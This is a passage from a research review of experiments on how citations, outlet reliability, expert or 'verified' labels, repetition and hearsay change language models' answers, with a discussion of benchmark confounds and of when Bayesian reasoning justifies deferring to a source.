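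Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a much cruder classifier to find out which signs remained. Its six features were whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much hedging it contains, how many words it has, and how long and how varied those words are. The classifier was 68.9 percent accurate on the 790 pairs. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5 percent.

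Answer length can also reveal whether an answer is accurate. In HaluEval's question-answering set, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. The same six features separated them with an AUC of 0.973. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from this set, so it has the same flaw.

Swapping a correct answer for a wrong option, as AuthorityBench does for science, medicine and law, avoids obvious negation but can leave other signs that a claim is false. Without seeing the questions, Chandak and colleagues' model answered 39 percent correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, where guessing would give 25 percent. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options, it answered 41 percent correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. Wrong options written by a language model may therefore be easier to spot than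 those written by people.

These results show that a trained classifier can find the signs, but an assistant that has never seen the dataset may not use them. Also, a model that answers correctly without seeing the question doesn't always do so from style. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink container, or it might infer that the question is about recycling, which requires knowledge.

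The most direct control is to write each false claim as a small edit of a true one, using edits that leave no consistent trace. Schuster, Shah and colleagues did something similar for FEVER. For each of 239 claims and its evidence, they wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence. Combining these gave 956 pairs in which each claim appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with evidence that refuted it, so the words of a claim carried no information about its label. A classifier based on BERT, an earlier language model, scored 86.2 percent on ordinary FEVER pairs but 58.3 percent on the new ones, where guessing would give 50.

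Later researchers can't simply reuse those labels to test what a model knows. The set labels "Tim Roth is an American actor" as supported when it appears with altered evidence that calls him American, although the real Tim Roth is English. A researcher who drops the evidence has to relabel each claim by whether it is actually true. The claims are still useful. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examined 316 of them and found explicit negations in only 22, since most edits replace a noun or a date. A negation detector reached an AUC of 0.543, close to chance. However, 88 of the claims had no partner with the opposite label, so pairing didn't control for confounds in those.

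Researchers can also limit associations between words and labels when they write a new dataset. For *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER, they checked for these associations while annotators were still writing claims. A classifier given only the claims reached 58 percent accuracy, against 56 percent for always choosing the most common label.

Namjoo and colleagues instead cleaned an existing dataset. Their program removes the pair of answers that contributes most to the classifier's success, retrains the classifier, and repeats this until the classifier performs close to chance. It then restores any pairs it can without raising the score above the limit. For TruthfulQA, this left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.915).

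The cleaned set is only known to be free of the six features used to clean it, and it may contain others that give away the answer. Models shown only the answer options did worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the HellaSwag benchmark, than on the original. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it scored 93 percent on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on HellaSwag. A claim-only classifier should therefore be a routine check on any set of true and false claims, and it should use the text itself as well as word counts.

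### Labels that come from the publisher

Datasets of real and fake news often label articles by outlet, because checking articles one by one is slow. Every article from an outlet that fact-checkers rate unreliable gets the label "unreliable". Truth and source are then the same variable, so balancing cannot separate them.

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy et al., 2021) gives an example from the 2018 version of NELA, a large collection of this kind. The *Daily Mail* reported that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and closely resembled the BBC's coverage from the same day, but NELA labels it unreliable because the *Daily Mail* has a low rating. Such collections do include true stories from unreliable outlets, but they label them incorrectly.

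Labeling articles by their outlet's reliability can severely distort scores. Suppose half of the articles come from reliable outlets and are all accurate, and the other half come from unreliable outlets and 80 percent of them are accurate. A perfect judge of content would agree with the labels on all of the first half and 20 percent of the second, and so would score 60 percent, while a model that judged only by the outlet would score 100 percent.

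Zhou and colleagues tested how much classifiers gained from recognising outlets. They first split NELA's articles at random between training and testing, so the same outlets appeared in both. They then split them by outlet, so the classifiers had never seen the test outlets. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50.

| Classifier | Outlets in both sets | No shared outlets |
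|---|---|---|
| Word counts, title only | 77.45 | 67.18 |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.22 | 70.40 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94 | 80.36 |

RoBERTa, a language model that reads the text in order, lost almost 17 points when it could no longer rely on familiar outlets, falling to 80.36 percent. The result varied widely with the choice of outlets, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points over five runs. Stories from the new outlets were still labeled by outlet rating, so a classifier could succeed by learning the style or topics that unreliable outlets share. The score therefore doesn't measure how well RoBERTa detects false stories. Verma's test, where performance fell nearly to chance, is more informative because it used individually checked claims.

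Labelling articles individually removes the direct link between label and publisher but can add a selection problem. FakeNewsNet takes its labels from fact-checking sites, one of which covers celebrity gossip. Zhou and colleagues found that names such as Brad, Pitt and Jenner were among the strongest signs of an unreliable article. A classifier that only counted the words in titles reached about 78 percent, while a much larger one that also read the articles reached 81 percent.

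For a crossed design, the researcher needs a verdict on each claim that doesn't depend on who published it. The researcher then has to remove every trace of the original outlet and attribute the claims to new outlets at random. Researchers can still use outlet ratings to set the source factor. Ashkinaze and colleagues did this, but took most of their correct answers from trivia questions, social surveys and World Bank statistics. They multiplied each correct number by a third, a half, one, two or three and attributed the result to an outlet, so an outlet's rating was unrelated to whether its claim was right.

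### Judges that see the source

Researchers often use a second language model to grade the replies. If the replies shown to this judge include the citation, it may influence the judge in the same way as the model under test. For example, a judge biased towards prestigious journals might miss errors in replies that cite one, which would make prestigious citations appear to reduce errors. Ravikiran and Vohra cite studies by Koo and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues as evidence that authority cues can change the verdicts of model judges.

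AuthorityBench's judge saw the correct label for each claim, which should make it less dependent on its own beliefs, but it also saw details of the source. The two people who checked a sample of 1,500 replies saw the citations too, because they were shown the original prompts. They agreed with each other 90.7 percent of the time, which is good, but an overall figure can hide a bias that affects only one condition. Suppose a judge mislabels 5 percent of all replies, always by marking a correct reply as an error when the prompt has a fabricated citation. If half of the prompts have fabricated citations, the measured error rate in that condition will be 10 points too high. Detecting such a bias requires calculating agreement separately for each cell.

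Hiding the source from the judge is a better safeguard. The judge needs only the claim, its correct label and the reply, with any mention of the citation removed. Chandak and colleagues showed how much a reference answer can help a judge, though they tested mathematics problems without source cues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek V3's agreement with a program that checks the mathematics was 0.72 when it had to decide for itself whether answers were correct and 0.98 when it only compared them with a reference answer. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97 on the comparison task. Researchers can also test a judge for bias by giving it the same reply with different sources attached and checking whether its verdict changes consistently.

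Ravikiran and Vohra avoided using a judge by asking for a single letter and extracting it with fixed rules. This rules out source bias in the scoring, but not every reply contains a valid letter. Across their four main source cues, they had to exclude 11.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies. If a cue makes a model more likely to refuse or hedge, excluding those replies hides part of the cue's effect, so studies should report them as a separate outcome for each condition.

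### Claims that the model knows unequally well

A source is more likely to change an answer that the model was unsure of. Ravikiran and Vohra estimated each question's difficulty for one model from how many of the other three answered it correctly without a cue. Models switched from a correct answer to the wrong option named in the cue on 6.6 percent of the easy English questions and 27.8 percent of the hard ones, although the estimate for hard questions is imprecise (13.9 to 41.7 percent). If one source happens to be assigned the harder claims, it will seem more persuasive than it is.

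Presenting every claim with every source keeps differences between claims from confounding comparisons between sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues applied the same principle in one measure, comparing a more reliable outlet with a less reliable one only when both gave the same number for the same question. Comparisons between groups of questions don't have this protection. In Ravikiran and Vohra's study, every model except GPT-5.4 followed wrong cues more often in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu combined than in English. But the questions in those languages weren't translations of the English ones, and without cues the models answered 48 percent of them correctly, compared with 62 percent in English. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore don't attribute the difference to language.

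Researchers often partly control for unequal knowledge by keeping only the questions that a model first answers correctly, but each model is then tested on a different set of questions. One correct answer is also weak evidence of knowledge. When Awuni and colleagues changed the order of the options and asked their 1,415 questions again, the models gave a readable and correct answer to only 611. Calling the wrong option correct had a slightly larger effect on those 611 (34.8 points) than on the full set (30.4 points). So answers that stay correct on a second test aren't necessarily more resistant to a confident assertion, and researchers can't assume which way unequal knowledge will bias a particular comparison.

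Unequal knowledge is hardest to control when comparing true claims with false ones, because no claim can be both. Suppose a citation pushes a model towards answering "false", but changes its answer only when it had slightly favoured "true". If the true claims are obscure and the false ones are absurd, the citation will make the model reject many more true claims but hardly any more false ones. The difference would look like an effect of the claims' truth. A researcher can check for this by measuring how strongly the model favours "true" or "false" for each claim when no source is present. The comparison should then use true and false claims that the model accepts by similarly narrow margins.

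## Which features of a source change a model's answer?

A source cue can indicate how reliable or well known a source is, what kind of person or institution it is, or how it arrived at its claim. Seven experiments from 2026 vary these features. They measure different outcomes, such as how far a numerical answer moves or how often a right answer becomes wrong, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

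### Reliable outlets and popular outlets

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a news outlet had given a certain number, and asked again. They measured the size of the update as the distance between the two answers. Across 13 models, update size had a rank correlation of 0.07 with the outlet's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

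Some of this weakness could come from differences in scale between questions, but the effect of reliability still seems to be tiny. A cautious revision of a population figure may be a million, while a complete change of mind about a percentage may be 20 points, so differences between questions can hide differences between outlets. But when two outlets gave the same number for the same question, the more reliable one produced the larger update only 51 or 52 percent of the time in every model, where chance would give 50.

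The design is orthogonal, but only one in five of the multiples the outlets gave is the correct answer, so any average source effect depends mostly on false claims. For the invented model with source effects of 20 points on true claims and 40 on false ones, the average would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36 points, compared with 30 in a balanced design.

The models knew more about the outlets than their updates suggest. When the researchers asked them to rate each outlet before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published reliability scores. The updates then had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but only 0.089 with the published scores. The models therefore misjudged some outlets and also made incomplete use of their own judgments. (If a model had already seen the claim when it rated the outlet, an implausible number could have lowered both the rating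 and the update, which would inflate the 0.46.)

The experiment also measured whether models changed their answers more when adopting a claim would improve them. For example, if the true value is 60 and a model first answers 50, adopting a claim of 60 would remove an error of 10, while adopting a claim of 120 would increase the error to 60. The correlation between update size and improvement ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. In matched pairs, newer and larger models generally did better on this measure but no better on source reliability.

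Update size does not measure direction. A model that first answers 100, is shown a source's figure of 300 and then answers 80 gets the same score as one that moves from 100 to 120, although only the second has moved toward the source. The questions are also all numerical, and the sources are all news outlets, whose reliability may vary by subject in ways that a single rating does not capture.

### Institutions, individuals and repeated claims

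Schuster and colleagues invented their sources so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned about particular outlets. They gave thirteen open models pairs of tables about fictional subjects. The two tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and one might be attributed to an invented government registry and the other to an invented social media account. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added the sources. If a model gives one nationality a probability of 50 percent without sources and 65 percent when the registry supports it, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position.

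Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which agrees with the small popularity effect for real outlets. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

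Repetition had a much larger effect than the type of source. The researchers put a government agency on one side of a disagreement and social media on the other, then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 points |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30.04 points |
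| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.17 points |

All the models favoured social media when the table appeared twice, whether it came from one account or two. When two accounts shared one table, the models still preferred the government. Repeating one account's table adds no evidence, but it had nearly the same effect as adding a second account with its own copy. The models were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text and only slightly to the number of sources.

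Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced its effect, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. In disagreements between government and social media, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points and raised the small preference for government from 3.4 to 9.1.

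The source a model calls more credible is not always the one it favours when claims conflict. The researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, across 195 combinations of model and source comparison. In 139 of these, the stated preference was in the same direction as the preference in the model's answers, and stronger, but in 38 it was in the opposite direction. Asking models about credibility is therefore a poor substitute for testing them with conflicting claims.

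The models had to choose between two options without reasoning first. When the researchers added a third option, "Can't be answered", most models rarely favoured it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement. With this option available, 11 of 13 models kept the same ranking of sources. The identical tables are less realistic, since web pages that repeat a claim usually reword it.

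### Experts, majorities and other assistants

Ravikiran and Vohra compared sources that give no reasons for their answers. After a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they asked it again and added that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. They named the same wrong option for every source. Models switched to it 41.1 percent of the time when told that a subject expert had chosen it, and 12.5 percent when told that most people had. The table shows the switching rate for each model.

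| Model | Subject expert | Most people | Another AI assistant | Student who guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% |

The expert had the largest effect in every model, but the order of the other sources varied between models. Qwen followed a student's guess almost as often as an expert's choice, while Claude almost never followed another AI assistant.

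Separate prompts attributed the correct option to an expert or to a majority. These prompts and the ones about the wrong option form a crossed design, in which acceptance means choosing the option the source named.

| | Expert | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Source names the correct option | 84.9% | 73.8% |
| Source names a wrong option | 52.4% | 25.6% |

These rates include questions that the models first answered wrongly, so the figures for wrong options are higher than the switching rates. Replacing the majority with an expert raised acceptance by 11.1 points for correct options and 26.8 points for wrong ones. Applying the signal detection formulas to these pooled rates gives a criterion of −0.55 and a sensitivity of 0.97 for the expert, compared with about 0 and 1.29 for the majority. The expert made the models much more likely to accept an option and somewhat worse at telling correct options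 from wrong ones. These estimates are rough because they combine four quite different models.

The study gives no baseline for how often models switch answers by chance, although its filler prompts could supply one. A random switch counts only if the model lands on the one wrong option in question, so the baseline is probably low, but rates as small as Claude's 1.3 percent might include no source effect. The published confidence intervals are also surprisingly wide, and fit a sample of about 500 questions per model rather than the 5,000 that the paper describes. The pooled gap between expert and majority is clear at either sample size, but the difference between 17.0 and 9.1 percent for GPT-5.4 is less certain.

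### Verified sources and users

A "verified source" misled seven of the eight models Kumar and Chopra tested, but a user who claimed expertise had almost no effect on some of them. For Grok 4.20, the verified source increased the share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the user increased it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the source increased it by 34.5 points, while the user reduced it by 3.1.

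Part of the source's advantage comes from the wording. The researchers gave five open models the same wrong answer in four notes of increasing authority. In every model, the most hedged note changed the fewest answers and the one citing a verified source changed the most, though the middle two didn't always follow the order of authority. Every note named the same answer, so mentioning the answer can't alone explain these differences.

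The main comparison sets a "verified" third-party source against an unverified user who is taking part in the conversation and is only "pretty sure", so it changes the speaker's role, credentials and stated confidence together. A control for the phrasing of the claim attributed identical words to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". Three models still followed the source more, by 20.1, 50.0 and 34.0 points. Separating the speaker's role from the speaker's credentials would require two more conditions, a verified user and an unverified third party.

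The evidence about internal activations comes from the same three models. The researchers averaged the activations across the words of each cue and subtracted the average for a neutral prompt, which gave a shift s for the source and a shift u for the user. The average of the two, m = (s + u) / 2, represents what the endorsements have in common. Removing the part of s − u that lies along m leaves a direction that distinguishes the source cue from the user cue.

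Adding or subtracting this direction changed the models' answers even though the prompt stayed the same. Shifting a source prompt toward the user signal removed 55 to 61 percent of the gap between the two cues, and shifting a user prompt toward the source signal made the model follow the user more. Shifts at random positions in the prompt had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models represent the two cues differently and that the difference affects their answers, though the direction may represent "verified" as much as who is speaking.

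Removing a whole direction separates the effects of sources and users less cleanly. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction reduced agreement with wrong sources by 77.5 points and slightly increased agreement with wrong users. In OLMo-3.1, it reduced agreement with sources by 64.3 points and agreement with users by 37.2. Removing the user direction in OLMo-3.1 reduced agreement with users by 33.8 points and had no effect on agreement with sources.

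Two of the five open models don't fit this account. In OLMo-2, removing a direction associated with the model's assistant persona reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction. In Gemma 4, removing the general direction for authority hardly changed the answers, although source cues easily misled the model. The largest effects elsewhere may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers often reported the best result from the many layers and strengths they tried. However, they fixed the settings for the source-user shift in advance and tested it on 512 new questions per model.

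### The appearance of rigour

Real sources often give evidence for their claims. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, one of four people in a group conversation supports an estimate with a description of methods, with or without statistics. Some of the statistics are impossible for the methods described. The experiment covers customer retention, advertising returns and disease prevalence.

When a source disagreed with everyone else, citing impossible statistics increased its influence about 74 percent as much as citing valid ones. Describing an inappropriate method in technical terms gave the source hardly any more influence than making a bare claim, so the models weren't simply responding to jargon.

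Results differ widely between subjects, which the average does not show. Another of the paper's measures is the source's share of the total influence that all four people have on the estimate. A share of 25 percent means equal weight. The first three columns of figures show this share averaged over the six models. The last column shows how often each model named the specific flaw when asked to review the claim by itself.

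| Subject | Methods only | Valid statistics added | Impossible statistics added | Flaw named in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 42.0% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 95–100% |
| Advertising returns | 64.2% | 76.7% | 78.8% | 0–23% |
| Disease prevalence | 65.2% | 73.8% | 79.3% | 20–97% |

For customer retention, the fabricated statistics had an impossible confidence interval, which was the easiest flaw to detect. They gained only about 30 percent as much influence as valid statistics, and Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave them almost no extra weight.

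The advertising flaw is much harder to notice. The source reports a p-value of 0.00003 from a test with 3,432 possible arrangements of the data, but the smallest p-value that test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. Most models rarely noticed this even when asked to look for flaws, so their failure to discount the result isn't evidence that they ignored a flaw they knew about. To a reader who misses the flaw, the smaller p-value looks like stronger evidence.

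The disease prevalence results are the best evidence that models can detect a flaw without acting on it. Five of the six models named the implausibly high correlation in at least 75 percent of isolated reviews, yet it influenced all six more than the valid one did. However, the review prompt asked for problems, and every model also criticised every valid claim. Naming the right flaw on request is easier than noticing it unprompted while weighing four estimates.

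Explicit instructions had mixed results. Telling Opus 4.5 to check whether the statistics were consistent lowered the source's influence from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones, on the scale from 0 (the others' average) to 1 (the source's value). The researchers call the overall result blanket skepticism because no model relied less on impossible statistics without also relying less on valid ones, but Opus clearly became better at distinguishing the two. A detailed checklist made Qwen rely more on both kinds.

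The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen and OLMo in one subject and tested them in another. When the models read all four sources together, the classifiers could tell appropriate from inappropriate methods (AUC 0.83 and 0.92) but not valid from impossible statistics (0.52 and 0.56). When the models read one source at a time, the average AUC for statistics rose to 0.87 and 0.88. That average counts a consistently wrong classifier as a success because it still separates the two groups. In several of the transfers between subjects, the classifier was consistently wrong, so the models don't seem to have one general signal for invalid statistics even when they read one source at a time.

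### Hearsay

A cue can affect an answer without naming or describing a source. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene and a statement about it, followed by new information that made the statement more or less likely. For example, the scene might be a man with a suitcase at a bus stop. The statement would be that he is going on holiday, and the new information would be that he is wearing a beach hat. The prompt introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

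Jhang compared the probabilities that models gave for the statement with and without the new information. When the prompt presented the information as something learned, the probability moved in the expected direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points, depending on the configuration. There were 15 configurations, each a model together with the way Jhang ran it, and some models appear more than once. In 13 of them, the average movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when the prompt attributed the information to "someone". The other two showed no clear difference. Some of these effects are reliable but smaller than 5 points, which Jhang had set as the smallest difference of interest.

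In seven configurations, hearsay also led to more answers that moved in the wrong direction. Jhang interprets this as a change in the direction of the effect as well as a reduction in its size. But if answers vary randomly between calls, a smaller average movement will also cause more of them to move in the wrong direction.

The experiment held the new information constant and gave every model both strengthening and weakening updates. The original dataset labels only the direction in which each update should move the probability, so the results can't show whether models give hearsay too much or too little weight.

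### Speakers and subjects

Ranking sources means assuming that their credibility doesn't depend on the topic. In the original study of the "Einstein effect", 10,195 people in 24 countries rated obscure statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual guru. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* compares six language models with a sample of 301 participants, who rated the scientist's statements 4.34 out of 7 on average and the guru's 3.69. The models mostly rated the same statements higher when they were attributed to the guru, whether they answered as themselves or as those participants.

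When the statements used physics vocabulary, the spiritual leader's rating fell by 0.40 to 4.60 points, and 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt format favoured the scientist. The statements were meaningless in both versions, so the models were matching speakers to vocabulary.

In a further experiment, the prompt listed 20 weekly river forecasts from each of two fictional villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. Models then rated the credibility of new claims from 0 to 100. All six rated a new river forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points higher when it came from the better forecaster. Five also rated claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever, 18.2 to 30.3 points higher when they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual causes of the same events, the difference was at most 5.8 points.

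The spiritual claims started near zero, which left little room for a poor forecaster to lower them. When the models instead answered as residents of a village where people accept that spirits exist, these claims started between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained large in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, was smaller in DeepSeek-V3, and disappeared in Qwen3.5. So for most of these models, low starting points don't fully explain the track record's limited effect. However, the experiment used only eight pairs of claims, and the change of perspective could have affected more than the starting points.

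### Where the findings agree

The studies appear to disagree about whether sources matter much because they measured different effects. Kumar and Chopra measured something close to the effect of having a source at all, and found that a verified source can lead a model to replace most of its correct answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared sources of different quality, and found that a reliable outlet has almost the same effect as an unreliable one.

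The cues also differ in how much information about the source the prompt gives. Words such as "verified" and "expert" state a source's standing directly, and the river forecasts include a full track record, but recognising a reliable newspaper depends on what the model learned about it in training. The largest effects come from information in the prompt. This may also explain why a journal's prestige had almost no effect in AuthorityBench, where citations gave only the journal's name. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by comparing the same outlets with and without their reliability ratings in the prompt.

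Ravikiran and Vohra found that telling a model what "most people" chose changed few correct answers. Schuster and colleagues found that two social media accounts could outweigh a government agency, but only when the table appeared twice. The effect was also small when both accounts appeared above a single table, a format closer to Ravikiran and Vohra's.

GPT-5.4 switched to the source's wrong answer on 44.7 percent of the trivia questions it had answered correctly when the source was verified, and on 17.0 percent of the multiple-choice exam questions it had answered correctly when the source was a subject expert. The gap could come from "verified" being a stronger word than "expert", from the questions, or from the answer format, and these two results can't separate these explanations.

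Findings on hearsay also appear to conflict. Jhang found that models shifted their answers less when someone had merely reported the information. Ashkinaze and colleagues worried that "the outlet said" might sound like hearsay, so they told two models that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement. The outlet's reliability still had little effect. Both results can be true, because confirmation might increase the shift for every outlet without making the model more sensitive to the outlet's reliability.

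## When a source changes the answer, is that a mistake?

Most of the experiments described so far count a switch from a right answer to a wrong one as a failure. But if someone is unsure which of two rivers is longer, and a geographer names the one they didn't pick, it is sensible for them to change their answer, even if the geographer turns out to be wrong. Whether a model made a mistake by switching depends on how sure it was and how much weight the source deserved, which a count of wrong answers doesn't measure.

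### Testimony as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far new evidence should change a belief. When the evidence is a source's report that something is true, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

Odds are the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a source would make the statement if it were true divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. A source that is equally likely to make the statement either way has a ratio of 1, so its report should not change the odds.

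Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model is 70 percent sure of A. A source that is right 90 percent of the time says B. The prior odds of B are 30/70, or 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 3.86. The model should therefore give B a probability of 79 percent. If it had started 98 percent sure of A, the same report would leave it 84 percent sure, and it should keep its answer. With two options, the model should switch only if the source's reliability is higher than its own confidence.

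The 90 percent has to apply to the question at hand. A source that is right 90 percent of the time overall may do much worse on hard questions, where the model is also unsure. The source's information also has to be independent of the model's. An expert who learned the answer from a textbook that the model has also learned from adds less than the formula suggests.

A source's report is stronger evidence when there are more options, because the source's errors are spread across more wrong answers. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of nine wrong options at random, the likelihood ratio in favour of the option it names is 9r / (1 − r).

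| Source's reliability | Likelihood ratio, two options | Likelihood ratio, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |

When a question has two options, a source that is right 20 percent of the time does worse than a coin toss, so if it says B, that is evidence for A. With ten options, guessing would be right only 10 percent of the time, so the same answer from the same source is weak evidence for B. If a model is 50 percent sure of A and spreads its remaining doubt evenly over the other nine options, the source's answer should raise the model's probability for B from about 6 to 12 percent and lower its probability for A to 47 percent.

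The rule for switching is the same as with two options. If the model's confidence in A is p and the rest is spread evenly, the prior odds of B against A are (1 − p) / 9p. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio cancels the nines and leaves (1 − p) / p × r / (1 − r), which is greater than 1 only when r is greater than p.

### Do models use a stated reliability?

In some prompts, Ravikiran and Vohra told the model that a source with 20, 50 or 90 percent accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. Many of the exam questions have ten options. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to that wrong option, and its last column gives the earlier figures for an unnamed subject expert.

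| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

If a model followed the rule above, its switching rate at each level of source reliability would equal the share of its correct answers in which its confidence was below that level. Gemma would have been less than 20 percent sure of about 1 percent of its correct answers, less than 50 percent sure of 9 percent, and less than 90 percent sure of 59 percent. That is believable for a model that got 59.4 percent of the questions right without any cue. Gemma's pattern is the closest of the four to what a careful reader would do, even though it looks the most gullible at 90 percent.

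Qwen's pattern is much harder to defend. To justify it, Qwen would have to assign a probability below 20 percent to about a quarter of its correct answers and above 90 percent to nearly all the others. More likely, it responds to the mention of an option, regardless of the source's stated reliability. It also followed a student's guess at least as often as a source with 90 percent reliability.

GPT-5.4's low, nearly flat rates could come from well-founded confidence or from ignoring most sources. The study did not record the model's confidence, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore decline to interpret the results as either excessive or appropriate trust.

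All four models followed the expert more often than the source with 90 percent reliability, although the margin is uncertain for GPT-5.4 and Gemma. If they were applying the same rule here, they would have to treat an unnamed expert as right on more than 90 percent of these difficult questions. Perhaps the word "expert" affects them in a way that a percentage doesn't.

Shapira and colleagues used the same three percentages with four newer models (two versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Claude 5) and found that the models adopted the source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. Ravikiran and Vohra picked the wrong option at random, while Shapira and colleagues asked another model to rate the options and used the most plausible wrong one. If a model assigns a probability of 50 percent to A and 30 percent to B, even a source with 50 percent reliability could justify a switch to B,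 unless the source is prone to the same error. Switching rates from the two studies therefore can't be judged against a single standard.

These results show whether the weight models give a source rises with its reliability, but not whether that weight is right. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, compared changes in a model's confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. In a supplementary analysis, advice against the model's first choice moved its confidence 3.40 times as far as it should have, while advice that supported the choice moved it 1.26 times as far. Bayes' rule does not justify this asymmetry, so the model was responding to the contradiction itself as well as to the evidence the advice provided.

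### Which switches an experiment counts

Suppose that on each of 100 two-option questions like the one above, a model is 70 percent sure of A and a source with 90 percent reliability says B. If both figures are accurate, B is right on 79 of the questions, so a model that always switches to B gets 79 right and one that never switches gets 21.

Now suppose a researcher keeps only the questions where the model's first answer was right and the source was wrong. Those are the 21, and the better model fails on all of them. Ravikiran and Vohra select questions this way for their main measure, which is why they describe it as a measure of instability rather than irrationality. Kumar and Chopra's flip rates have the same limitation. If a model treats a "verified" source as right 99 percent of the time, it should give up any answer it holds with less than 99 percent confidence.

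Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the evidence the model had at the time. The model doesn't have the answer key, and good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer.

A related problem is that sources in a balanced design carry no information about whether a claim is true, although they usually do outside the test. The design pairs each source with true and false claims equally often, so a reliable source is as likely to appear with a true claim as with a false one (a likelihood ratio of 1). In the benchmark by Khurana and colleagues, for example, real citations are no more likely than fabricated ones to accompany true claims. The design needs this property to measure the effects of claim content and source separately.

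A model that uses sources as it would in ordinary text will lose points on such a test. Suppose a model can judge 80 percent of claims correctly from their content. In ordinary text, half of the claims come from an encyclopedia, where 90 percent are true, and half come from a forum, where 50 percent are true. The best policy is to accept every claim from the encyclopedia, which is correct 90 percent of the time instead of 80, and to judge the forum's claims by their content.

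| | Accuracy in ordinary text | Accuracy in a balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores sources | 80% | 80% |
| Uses sources as evidence | 85% | 65% |

The second model scores 15 points lower on the test, although it is the better one to consult in other settings. Its accuracy drops only on the encyclopedia's claims, from 90 percent to 50.

Suspicion can be reasonable for the same reason. People who invent references probably also get their facts wrong more often. A model that noticed something odd about a citation would then have grounds to doubt the claim, and so would reject more true claims. The extra suspicion that fabricated citations caused in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B therefore isn't obviously a fault in reasoning.

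If the prompt told the model that the experimenters assigned sources at random, so that each source is right half of the time, the model would no longer have any reason to follow the encyclopedia. The 15-point loss would then be a mistake by any standard.

### Facts that the model already knows

The Bayesian defence of deference doesn't cover cases where a source of ordinary reliability contradicts something the model knows well. If a model is 99.9 percent sure that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and a source with 90 percent reliability denies it, the model should still be 99.1 percent sure. Only a source that is wrong less than once in a thousand times would justify changing the answer. Changed answers on elementary facts are therefore much better evidence of excessive deference than changed answers on difficult exam questions.

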